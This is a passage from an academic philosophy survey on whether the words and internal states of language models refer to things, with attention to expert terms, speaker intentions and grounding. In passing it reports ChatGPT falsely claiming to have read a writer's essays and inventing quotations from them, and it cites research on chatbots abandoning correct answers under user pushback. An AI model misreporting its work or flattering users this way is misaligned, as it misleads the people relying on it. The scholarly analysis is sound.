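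Someone could reject the theory of explanation and say that the externalist only had to explain why "water" refers to H₂O, not settle every contrast. Ostertag replies that pointing to the history no longer explains anything once everyone in the discussion knows that oxygen was there all along.

This is an old difficulty for causal theories, called the *qua problem*, and it affects most expert terms. Everything that anyone has correctly called a beech was also a tree and a plant. So Ostertag is right that history alone can't be the whole explanation. But human speakers face the same difficulty, and nobody concludes that Luke's word "water" fails to refer. Something makes it refer to water rather than oxygen, most likely what people did with the words. Botanists refused to call elms "beeches", and chemists gave oxygen its own name. Those people had beliefs and could tell the kinds apart. Mandelkern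 and Linzen need to deny only that *every* user must have such abilities. If someone earlier in the chain settled what the word refers to, a later user could inherit that reference along with the word.

Ostertag's criticism has more force on the question of what a later user must do to inherit a word's reference. Kripke requires the hearer to intend to preserve the word's reference, and Ostertag takes this intention to be an essential part of what grounds reference. A chain without it is not the chain Kripke described. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle stops models' words from referring if models have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

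His reply therefore refutes the short form of the argument, in which the history of the training text is enough by itself to give the model's words their reference. It does not refute the longer form, which already depended on the model having the right connection to that history. Koch defends a Kripkean version of the longer form for names and kind terms.

### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, raise a broader objection. They are *internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds rather than by links between words and things.

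They first concede that if "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, then we can't call the model's biography of Peano true or false, except relative to how a reader interprets it. They think this would undermine public checking of what models produce. They also allow that the externalist argument works for names and natural kind terms, provided that a causal theory of reference is right about those words. But the argument doesn't extend to the whole vocabulary. The history of "democracy" leads back to concepts, not to an object that someone once named, and it is unclear what "here" could refer to in the output of a model that has no location in the conversation. That seems correct, but it doesn't weaken the externalist argument for natural kind terms such as "beech" and "electron".

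Some of their other objections are weaker. They point out that a model's tokens need not be units with any history of use. One OpenAI tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But printing presses once assembled words from single letters, and the printed words still referred. They also imagine a model that trains only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and that becomes as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that nothing philosophical would follow. This example is a problem for anyone who treats ordinary-looking behaviour as evidence of membership, because the ant-trained model would behave the same way. The appeal to history supports their conclusion, because nobody ever used those trails to talk about anything.

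Their central claim, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson made in 1950, is that people refer, not words. They argue that Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects an intention behind the message but not the trail. They add that a virus on the phone might have produced Luke's message. But this shows only that a reader can be wrong about which case they are in. If a virus did produce the message, a reader who thinks it is from Luke is mistaken, which would be impossible if the difference lay wholly in the reader's own state.

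If Baggio and Murphy are right about reference in general, both the short and long forms of the inheritance argument fail. But then Putnam's word "beech" doesn't refer to beeches either, and models are no worse off than people in this respect. Baggio and Murphy still suggest that when an AI system summarises articles on electrons, its text is *about* electrons, just as it would be if a person had written it, although the system does not refer to electrons. For judging whether the summary is true, that comes close to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted.

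### From the photocopier to the language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer an account of reference that does not require membership of a speech community, which seems to be a condition on speakers. They start from a view they call *bibliotechnism*, which builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies. On this view, language models pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

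An *inscription* is one written instance of a word. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", that inscription has *basic* reference, which by definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word in the thousandth printed copy of the biography has *derivative* reference, because it refers to Shakespeare through a causal chain that leads back to what the biographer wrote. No one has to supervise the copying. If a loose page blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare on the copies, though nobody would say that the photocopier intends anything or belongs to a speech community.

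This also makes Ostertag's question about oxygen less of a problem. A photocopy of the word "water" refers to whatever the original referred to, so an explanation of why the original refers to water and not oxygen also applies to the copy.

But language models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so they aren't simply photocopiers. Lederman and Mahowald approach language models through a series of simpler models called *n-grams*, which choose each word based only on the *n* − 1 words before it.

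If *n* is very large, say 1,000, the model copies passages from its data. Its words refer and its sentences mean something for the same reason that those on a photocopy do.

At the other end is the *unigram* model, which ignores context. Lederman and Mahowald describe it as repeatedly picking an inscription at random from its data and copying it. Each word still traces back to an original, so "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare. The output is almost always gibberish, but very rarely the model will happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that this string has no more meaning than sand dunes that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. The biographer put those words together to make a claim, whereas the model copied each word separately and their arrangement came from no one. The string therefore lacks what Lederman and Mahowald call the "glue" that binds words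 into a sentence.

A *bigram* model predicts each word from only the previous word. Suppose its training data consist of two sentences, "Arthritis affects the joints" and "Beetles damage the bark". After "the", it is equally likely to produce "joints" or "bark", so half of its sentences that begin "Arthritis affects the" will end with "bark". Even when it produces "Arthritis affects the joints", the word "arthritis" has no influence on the choice of "joints". A bigram model's short phrases may mean something, because it copies them reliably. Lederman and Mahowald think its longer sentences probably don't, though they call this a borderline case.

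In one thought experiment, a machine produces new sentences by replacing each name in a sentence with another name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, but it is hard to deny that it means something, even if no human has ever considered it. The name and the sentence frame come from different sources, but they form a meaningful sentence because the machine reliably preserves the structure of what it is given.

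Preserving grammar is not generally enough for a model's words to inherit reference, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that a model must be *causally sensitive to the intelligibility* of its data. As a rough test, the model should reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible data and unintelligible text when trained on unintelligible data. A unigram model fails because it produces gibberish in both cases. Modern language models seem to pass, since nearly everything they write is intelligible and a model trained on gibberish would surely write gibberish.

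Copying links a model's individual words to the words people have used. Causal sensitivity extends this link to sentences, because it makes the model's arrangement of words depend on how people have put words together to say things. It also answers the worry about tokens. A photocopier responds to ink marks rather than words, but this doesn't matter as long as the copy has the same words as the original.

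One apparent weakness of this account is the idea of copying. A language model has no stored inscriptions to copy from, only parameters that reflect the combined influence of all the inscriptions in its training text. This causes no trouble for "Peano", because nearly all the originals refer to the same man. But the originals of "stress" come from both engineers and psychologists, and something has to determine which of them a given output inherits its reference from. Mandelkern and Linzen see a similar problem for their own view, since a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave much of what it refers to indeterminate. They add that this is also true of people, on a smaller scale.

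The argument is also weak where it moves from copies to new sentences. A photocopy repeats a use of a word that an author intended, but a new sentence looks more like a new use, so someone who agrees with Kripke could accept that the photocopy refers and still deny that the new sentence does. The best reply is the name-swapping machine, since nobody intended its sentence about Obama, yet the sentence seems false rather than meaningless. This is only an intuition about one imaginary machine, though a fairly firm one. It doesn't show that names a model has just invented refer, because they have no earlier uses to inherit reference from.

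Inherited reference also guarantees little about what a model can do. A photocopied medical textbook refers to arthritis but can't answer questions about it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference through text but argues that a historical chain does not explain how this inheritance guides a model's behavior, such as when it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

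### Theories of reference built for humans

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, agree that we should explain what AI systems represent by looking outside them. They compare this to explaining a banknote's value, which we can't do by examining its threads or molecules. But they think existing externalist theories have "crippling anthropocentric biases".

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that refuses a woman named Lucie a mortgage. They ask what makes its output mean that she is *high risk*. Kripke's account does not apply as it stands, because SmartCredit never pointed at anything and named it, and it has no intention to use a term as others do. Cappelen and Dever propose removing the features of the theory that apply only to humans, while keeping enough of it to be useful. They suggest that training takes the place of naming.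 On this view, SmartCredit's output is about high risk because programmers labelled past cases as high or low risk and adjusted the network until its answers matched the labels.

This leaves many choices open. If a programmer wrongly labels three people as high risk, SmartCredit could represent *being high risk* or *being high risk or one of those three*. Even the scoring method may affect which property a network tracks. If the network lowers its estimate for a truly high-risk applicant from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under one common score and by half under another. Cappelen and Dever would settle such questions by choosing the theory that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge.

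One of their cases, especially relevant to expert terms, is a cancer detector that learns from labelled examples and then keeps adjusting its categories as it processes data from new patients. Eventually its classifications conflict with many of the original labels. It might have become better than doctors at detecting cancer, found a medically sounder category that only partly overlaps with cancer, or started tracking something of no interest. They think we can't determine whether its output is still about cancer by simply applying Kripke's model.

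We shouldn't assume that reference requires a human way of passing on words. But when a theory can be adjusted so freely, it is hard to see what could count against it. A rule that favours whatever is most informative for us also makes a system's reference depend partly on what its users want to know. Mandelkern and Linzen think that less revision is necessary, which is plausible for models trained on text. SmartCredit needed a substitute for naming because it had no words to inherit, whereas a language model trains on words that people have already used to name things.

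Grindrod also applies two existing theories to language models, both of which place less weight on the speaker's intention to preserve reference. One comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who doubted that this intention is enough. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood reports and applied it to the island, and although he meant to follow earlier usage, the name now refers to the island. Evans instead describes a *naming practice* with *producers*, who deal with the named thing directly and add information about it, and *consumers*, who pick up the name and the information from others, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle".

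A language model fits Evans's description of a consumer well. It has absorbed a lot of the information that goes with a name, and it depends entirely on producers to keep the practice of using the name connected to the world. For "beech", the producers would be botanists, foresters and anyone else who can recognise the tree. The comparison requires a change to Evans's theory, however, because he thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice.

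The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She explains a word's meaning by its *function*, the effect that has led people to go on using it. Speakers keep using "beech" because it helps hearers form beliefs about beeches, and hearers keep responding to it because those beliefs are often true. On this view, an instance of the word gets its meaning from that history, not from an accompanying mental state. But the function has to help explain why the word appeared on this occasion, which it does not do in the ants' case. It does in the model's case if training has made the model's choice of words depend on the factors that lead people to choose them. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this would not show that a model does anything intentionally, and so gives no reason to attribute mental properties to the model. That limit is fair, but it is not an objection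 to the conclusion, since the question was about the model's words.

### False sentences about expert terms

Suppose a model outputs "Electrons are positively charged particles with a mass of about 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms". This description fits positrons, which have the same mass as electrons but the opposite charge. If the model's word referred to whatever best matched its description, the sentence would be a true statement about positrons. On the inheritance view, "electrons" refers to electrons because the physicists who wrote about them used the word that way, so the sentence is false.

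Kripke argued that speakers who say false things about Peano can still refer to him by using his name, and Lederman and Mahowald reach the same conclusion about language models. On their account, a meaningful sentence must be intelligible but need not be true, so a model that prints "Shakespeare was born in 2023" has produced a false sentence about Shakespeare.

Ordinary criticism of chatbots already assumes that their words refer to what ours do. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It replied that it had read every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. To call these replies false, we have to take "read" to mean reading and the quotations to be about her essays. Stone and Stojnić conclude that meaning is a low bar, and that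 calling a chatbot's output meaningful does not endorse it. Similarly, if a model reports that arthritis has spread to a patient's thigh, the report is a mistake about arthritis, because the model inherited the word's reference from people. It is not a correct report of some other condition that the model calls "arthritis".

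## Does a model need intentions of its own to refer?

On Kripke's account, someone who learns the name "Peano" from another speaker must intend to use it for the same man that speaker does. It is doubtful that a language model can intend this. Stone and Stojnić present the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful text, text is meaningful only if its producer had suitable communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Each claim has philosophers who reject it.

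### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that chatbots produce meaningful text. Their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* begins with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" could mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and they hold that her intention decides which. In their most persuasive case, Sita thinks the bat in the window is an animal, while everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and assumes she means that. They expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If it is, her word referred to the animals, even though every listener thought she meant the sports equipment.

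Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the most natural reading is that Maya wore the glasses. But a reader who knows that Sita needs her red glasses to see far will probably think that Sita did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model printed these sentences without intending either reading, there would be no fact about which was correct.

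They then extend the argument to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and the conventions that give it one vary from place to place. "Boot" means a kind of footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. A speaker who uses the word has to be following one community's conventions, and they think only the speaker's intentions can determine which. These intentions don't have to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she intends the animal if the animal concept is what leads her to say "bat".

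Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these implicit intentions. A model's tokens often don't match meaningful units. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in its workings marks its data as language. Training rewards only prediction, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict a token. The model also represents "bat" by the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.

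The claim about "bat" is wrong for current models because only the starting vector is the same in every context, as with "stress". An internal state that differs with the sense of the word and affects what comes next is much like what Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in Sita. They could still say that vectors, however distinct, can be interpreted in endless ways and so are not about either kind of bat. That is a separate objection, about whether a model's internal states stand for anything, and ambiguous words don't especially support it.

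Even if a model's outputs are meaningless, they seem meaningful, and people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this through *ersatz meaning*. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, nothing determines what "bat" means in that answer. The user takes it to mean the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. In effect, the user pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the answer. The pretence is worthwhile because it often leads to true beliefs.

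This explains how readers interpret the text, but not why the pretence works so much better with a language model than with ants. The obvious reason is that the model's words follow the pattern of words people used to talk about bats. The view also has an awkward result for expert terms. If a model outputs the sentence "Your arthritis has spread to your thigh" to a patient, then on this view it has not told her anything false, but only printed a string likely to give her a false belief.

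Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier preserves the meaning of the original. They deny that a language model preserves meaning in this way. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing could end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours. They conclude that models are sensitive only to the statistics of text and not, as Lederman and Mahowald claim, to its intelligibility. But English* is intelligible to its speakers, so the example changes only what the text means, not whether it is intelligible. A photocopier would also produce identical pages from an English original and an English* one, and each copy would still mean what its original meant.

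### Words that people do not intend

Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires communicative intentions, for people as well as for chatbots. Someone who says "tennis bat" when they intend to say "tennis racket" has still said "bat", with its usual meaning. In the psychological models that Stone and Stojnić rely on, an idea activates several related entries in a speaker's mental vocabulary, and the most active entry drives what the speaker says. They conclude that this entry determines which word the speaker has used, whatever the speaker intended. The word's meaning then depends on the history that links the entry to the word's origin. The "racket" in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, whereas the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

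This account also implies that Sita's remark was about the animal and was false, because the entry for the animal produced it. Her case therefore doesn't show that intentions determine reference, and slips of the tongue suggest that they don't.

Another of their examples is weaker. A doctor means to remind a child about a school test but accidentally sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who carries out a test on a patient. The message was meaningful although the doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything. But the doctor did intend those words, in English, for somebody, and even a person who makes a slip is trying to speak English. These cases show that a word can have its meaning even if the speaker didn't intend to use that word or address that reader, but they don't settle whether the speaker needs some general intention to speak the language.

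Rhee argues that reference can't depend on anything as private as intentions, because nobody finds out what other people refer to by inspecting their thoughts. But how we discover what a word refers to may not be what makes it refer. Sita's listeners misread her because what she referred to depended partly on something they could not observe.

### What the borrower of a name has to do

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce refer anyway. He means semantic reference, not speaker reference. He notes that Kripke's condition can be read as stronger or weaker, and as applying either when a speaker first learns a name or every time they use it. The table gives his verdict on each version.

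| What the speaker needs | When learning the name | At each later use |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to refer to a particular person | Too strong | Too strong |
| An intention to refer to whoever others refer to | Plausible for people | Too strong |
| No intention to use the name differently | Too weak | Enough |

If using a name to refer required having a particular person in mind, speakers would need to know who that person was, and Kripke's examples show that they often don't. It is also unrealistic to expect speakers to form a new intention to follow others' usage each time, because people mostly use names automatically. So once a name is part of someone's vocabulary, it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. But learning a name requires more than starting to make the same sound as other people. Something has to ensure that the new speaker's use continues theirs.

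The philosophers Kipper and Soysal object that if intentions mattered only at the start, nobody could later give a familiar name a new reference. Koch answers that speakers can do this, because an intention to deviate changes the reference whenever a speaker forms it. It is only the intention to conform that speakers don't need to renew.

When people learn a name, they keep its reference the same by intending to use it as the person they learned it from did. Koch argues that pretraining does this in a language model, because developers build the model to apply words in the same way as the training text does. Kripke required this intention to exclude people who take a name and use it for something else, such as someone who names a pet aardvark Napoleon. Koch reasons that a system that cannot reuse names in this way doesn't need an intention to avoid it.

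The same reasoning seems to apply to a parrot that has learned to repeat "Peano". A sound recording of the name also refers to Peano, so the parrot case need not be a reason to reject the reasoning. Koch's claim is about words, so he can accept that the parrot's word refers without crediting the parrot with thoughts about mathematicians.

Names with several bearers are more of a problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are named Muhammad. They argue that if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. They raise this against Cappelen and Dever, but it affects Koch too. Koch can answer this case because he allows a chatbot to pick up a name's reference from a message in the conversation, and the chatbot gets the customer's name from the customer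 or the bank's records.

When a name comes only from training text, the surrounding words usually determine what it refers to. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), a response to Koch, gives the example of "Aristotle", the name of both a philosopher and a Greek shipping magnate. In a sentence about the four causes, it refers to the philosopher. Green accepts that sometimes nothing determines which one is meant, and notes that people's words are sometimes ambiguous too.

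### From names to expert terms

Koch extends his argument to words for kinds. Kripke imagined someone introducing "gold" by pointing at some samples and declaring gold to be the substance that almost all of them are made of. After that, people pass the word on as they would a name. Koch thinks a language model only has to receive the word, so it doesn't matter that the word was introduced differently from a name. His examples include "elm tree", "pneumococcus" and "electron".

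Koch goes further, using Christian Nimtz's notion of a *paradigm term*. For example, whether something is water depends on whether it is the same liquid as certain samples, given what those samples actually are. Many words outside natural science work similarly. His examples include "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball.

Terms that get their extension from a definition don't fit this pattern. "Prime number" applies to whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, and examining samples could not show that 9 is prime. Doctors commonly count an adult as obese at a body mass index of 30 or more, a threshold that people chose. On De Brabanter and Leclercq's account, "arthritis" also gets its extension from a definition.

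These terms make up a large part of expert vocabulary. Koch's stated conclusion doesn't cover them, but his reasoning may still apply, since what he says about training doesn't depend on how a word first got its extension. Burge's patient had the definition of "arthritis" wrong but still borrowed the word. He showed his deference by accepting the doctor's correction, and an equivalent is harder to find in a model. Chatbots also accept corrections, but Stone and Stojnić cite research in which chatbots frequently abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, so a model's agreement is weak evidence that it defers to experts.

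Green also points out that Koch does not discuss logical words such as "all", "not" and "possibly". These words don't name kinds of thing, but a sentence that contains them can be true or false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's "and" means *and*, even if the model follows the logical rules for it perfectly. They argue that an electronic circuit can have the same structure, so "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things that already have content. They assume that the sentences a model joins with "and" are meaningless, so their argument is not extra evidence that the model's outputs are meaningless.

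### Does the continuity survive post-training?

In his reply to Green, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch describes models as designed and fine-tuned to imitate human language use as closely as possible. This fairly describes pretraining, but post-training rewards answers that raters prefer or a program can check, whether or not a person would have written them. Stone and Stojnić note that a system for scoring answers might favour certain words regardless of what they meant in context.

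Koch could answer that a name already in use keeps its reference unless the user intends to deviate, and that a model, on his assumption, can't form such an intention. But if training can take the place of an intention to conform, it can presumably also take the place of an intention to deviate. Suppose a developer rewarded a model, over many thousands of answers, for writing "beech" wherever a botanist would write "elm". It would be odd to insist that the model's "beech" still referred to beeches. Koch grants in a footnote that someone could train a system to depart from human usage, and says only that developers don't train current models this way.

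How post-training affects reference depends on what it rewards in practice. Raters, like other speakers of the language, take "beech" to mean beeches, and a rater who knows trees will mark down an answer that is false on that reading. Grading medical answers against a key written by doctors has the same effect. So post-training probably leaves the reference of most terms unchanged, though it does this by correcting the model's answers rather than by training it to imitate text.

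This protection is weaker where the raters don't know a term's expert sense. It is also weaker where the reward depends only on the final answer, since the words in the model's reasoning could then drift in reference. The reference of "Madagascar" changed even though Marco Polo didn't intend to change it, so a model's lack of intentions would not prevent such drift. Koch's premise is probably true of most expert terms in current models, but only because of how developers happen to train those models.

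### Austin and grammatical competence

Green thinks Koch's argument is needlessly controversial. He denies that models use words in exactly the same way as the people who wrote the training text. People don't seem to learn words by building vectors, and a model that cannot see cannot look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch replies that he meant only that models continue people's practice of using a name, whatever the mechanism. This seems right, since Putnam couldn't pick out a beech either but was still using the same word as botanists.

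Green's own proposal comes from J. L. Austin's work on what people do when they speak. In a *phatic act*, someone utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. A person who knows a little Swahili grammar can say "Mbwa anabweka" as a sentence with a noun and a verb without knowing what either word means. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would contain no words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Grammar does influence a language model's output, so Green concludes that models perform phatic acts and that their words, including "not" and "all" as well as names, carry their standard meanings. He takes no position on whether models understand the words or can commit themselves to a claim, as someone does in making an assertion.

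Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to require an intention. He borrows the example of someone whose cough sounds like "go" but who has not said the word. This doesn't count against Green, because grammar doesn't influence a cough, just as it doesn't influence how dust settles. Koch has a better example, also borrowed, in which an American soldier captured by Italian troops recites a line of German he doesn't understand, hoping to pass for a German. Koch thinks this is a phatic act only because the soldier intends to produce a German sentence.

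Koch's own counterexample is more damaging. Suppose a competent English speaker makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, by coincidence, someone has that name. The speaker can use it in a grammatical sentence without referring to that person. Green could say that the made-up name and the real one are different words. But they are grammatically alike, since both are names, and they differ because only one has a history that leads to the person, which is Koch's explanation. Grammatical competence may help explain how a model's words form sentences, but it can't explain why "beech" refers to beeches and not to elms.

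### The intentions of designers

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a model's words can refer, but thinks the intentions of the model's designers make this possible. He argues that training breaks Kripke's chain because it uses online posts only as data about word sequences. Similarly, someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant was saying.

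In one of Wheeler's examples, a father and son both called Samuel share an email account, and their bank sends automatic messages to each. A given "Samuel" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. A thermostat that displays the correct temperature is displaying a truth, because its makers designed it to. ChatGPT's designers similarly set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers, and they succeeded. Wheeler contrasts ChatGPT with an exact duplicate that came into existence by accident, without training on human writing. The duplicate's output would not be true, even if it matched ChatGPT's word for word.

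His case against the chain rests partly on ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. These are poor evidence, since according to one of them, such answers repeat public documentation. Another answer he prints even describes the model's words as inheriting their reference from human sources. The comparison with counting is also misleading, because counting "and"s produces no new ones, whereas a model produces new instances of words, as a photocopier does.

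Stone and Stojnić accept that designers' intentions can explain the output of older systems, such as programs that turn weather data into a written forecast. Engineers built those systems to express particular information in particular words. Nobody built chatbots that way, so when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" about Guinzburg's essays, no designer had decided that the phrase should refer to them.

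The bank's messages fit Koch's account fairly well, because each "Samuel" comes from a form that one of the two men filled in. The way people have used each word distinguishes "beech" from "elm", whereas the designers' general intention to build something truthful is the same for both words. Wheeler himself accepts that meaning depends on the human origin of the training text. The designers' intentions may help to explain why a model continues people's use of a word, but they don't replace that use.

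### Names that nobody has used before

A model can't inherit the reference of a name it has just made up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody in the training text had used it for him.

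In a second task, a model draws a new picture with text characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this and did not test it systematically. That assumption looks safe now that models routinely write code for diagrams and label the parts.

If models have no intentions, some person's intentions must explain the reference of these new names. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people, starting with the raters who provide feedback in post-training. They expect, however, that models without this feedback could do the tasks well enough to give us equal reason to think that the new names those models use refer.

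The intentions could instead come from the model's creators. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended every reading to stand for a temperature. But suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to use as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could produce a meaningful "Marion Starlight". This case counts against both the appeal to creators' intentions and Wheeler's proposal.

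The user who writes the prompt may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the answer would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well if a program had generated the same prompt at random. Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to readers, like Cappelen and Dever's, most promising. But they worry that a reader can just as easily understand a sentence formed by wind in the sand, even though that sentence means nothing.

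Another explanation starts from inherited reference. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description. "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" already refer, so "Marion Starlight" could refer to whoever best fits what GPT-4 wrote. But GPT-4 also credited Starlight with a famous pamphlet supporting the third estate, which sounds more like Emmanuel Sieyès. Kripke's Gödel example also counts against letting the best fit decide the referent. Besides, a description introduces a name only if someone uses it for that purpose, rather than to say more about a person they have already named, and using it for that purpose seems to require an intention.

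Lederman and Mahowald therefore take seriously the possibility that models have intentions. They appeal to *interpretationism*, which they trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, among others. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is simple and predicts what the system would do in other circumstances. A falling apple doesn't count as wanting to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. But the view does attribute desires and intentions to someone buying a coffee, since an explanation in terms of their cells would be far more complicated, without enough extra accuracy to make up for it.

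By this test, GPT-4 plausibly intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, because that intention would predict how it answers further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. In their view, having such states doesn't require special intelligence, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

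Researchers could check the prediction by continuing the conversation many times from the same point and asking who Starlight was. If GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre, it should name him almost every time. If it was only keeping its description consistent, some runs might name Louis de Saint-Just, who also sat on the Committee and died in the same purge. Even if the answers were consistent, the model might only be predicting what a person playing this guessing game would write, and the intention would then belong to the imagined player. An interpretationist could reply that if the model behaves in every circumstance as though it had the intention, then it has it. Someone who thinks that intentions require more than the right behaviour will not accept this.

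Lederman and Mahowald mention a simpler response, that most of a model's words refer but its newly invented names do not. This raises little difficulty for "beech" or "electron", which people used long before there were language models. It would be harder to accept for a term that a model coined for a mathematical object it had constructed. Mathematicians who took up the term would use it to refer to the object, and if the model's term had not referred, they must have given it that reference themselves.

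## Do a model's internal states stand for things in the world?

Even if a language model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, nothing inside the model may stand for the things those words refer to. When a photocopier prints "Electrons have negative charge", the word "electrons" refers to electrons, but nothing inside the machine stands for them. The copier only reproduces the shapes of the ink, as it would with a doodle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that people can interpret vectors in endless ways was to the claim that a model's internal states stand for things.

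The answer matters because a state that stands for electrons can represent them correctly or incorrectly. Such states might explain how a model can write sentences about electrons that no physicist has written and get most of them right, which it could not do just by copying text.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a vector could refer to something in the world without a human interpreter to give it meaning, when the model only does arithmetic on it. They call this the *vector grounding problem*, an update of Harnad's worry about the Chinese dictionary. Their question is separate from whether models understand anything, since some neurons in the visual cortex plausibly represent edges without understanding them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) similarly argue that a model's activations, the patterns of numbers that arise as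 it processes text, refer to objects and can be true or false.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The table applies each of them to "electron".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "electron" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Electrons themselves |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual or motor representations, such as an image of a particle's track |
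| Relational | Other words, such as "atom" and "negative charge" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means, as when a student and a teacher check that they are using the word alike |
| Epistemic | Stored information, such as a database entry on electrons |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. We would still need to explain what makes a database entry, or the teacher's use of the word, about electrons. Harnad's own solution, a form of sensorimotor grounding, connects "zebra" to images of horses and stripes but doesn't explain why those images are of horses and stripes. If the explanation is that horses caused the images, that causal link is a form of referential grounding. They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences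 people draw with them.

### Two conditions, applied to "electron"

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of referential grounding from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that use a state's function to explain what it represents. A state has to meet two conditions.

To represent something, a model's internal state must carry information about it and also be capable of misrepresenting it. Carrying information is not enough, because every effect carries information about its cause. Smoke, for example, carries information about the fire that causes it but can't misrepresent that fire.

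The state must therefore also have the function of carrying that information, and it gets this function from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because detecting edges made them useful. When an optical illusion makes these neurons respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the scene.

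Suppose a model has an internal state that is strong whenever a passage concerns electrons, even if the passage only mentions "the particle J. J. Thomson discovered in 1897". The state is causally linked to electrons because electrons affected instruments, physicists wrote about the results, and training on those writings shaped the model's parameters. The link is indirect, but so is most people's. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

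However, an edge-detecting neuron responds when an edge is present, while the electron state responds to text about electrons rather than to their presence, since electrons are everywhere. By itself, then, the state indicates only the topic of a passage. It can contribute to a claim about electrons only in combination with other states, for example when it and a state for electric charge together lead the model to write "negative".

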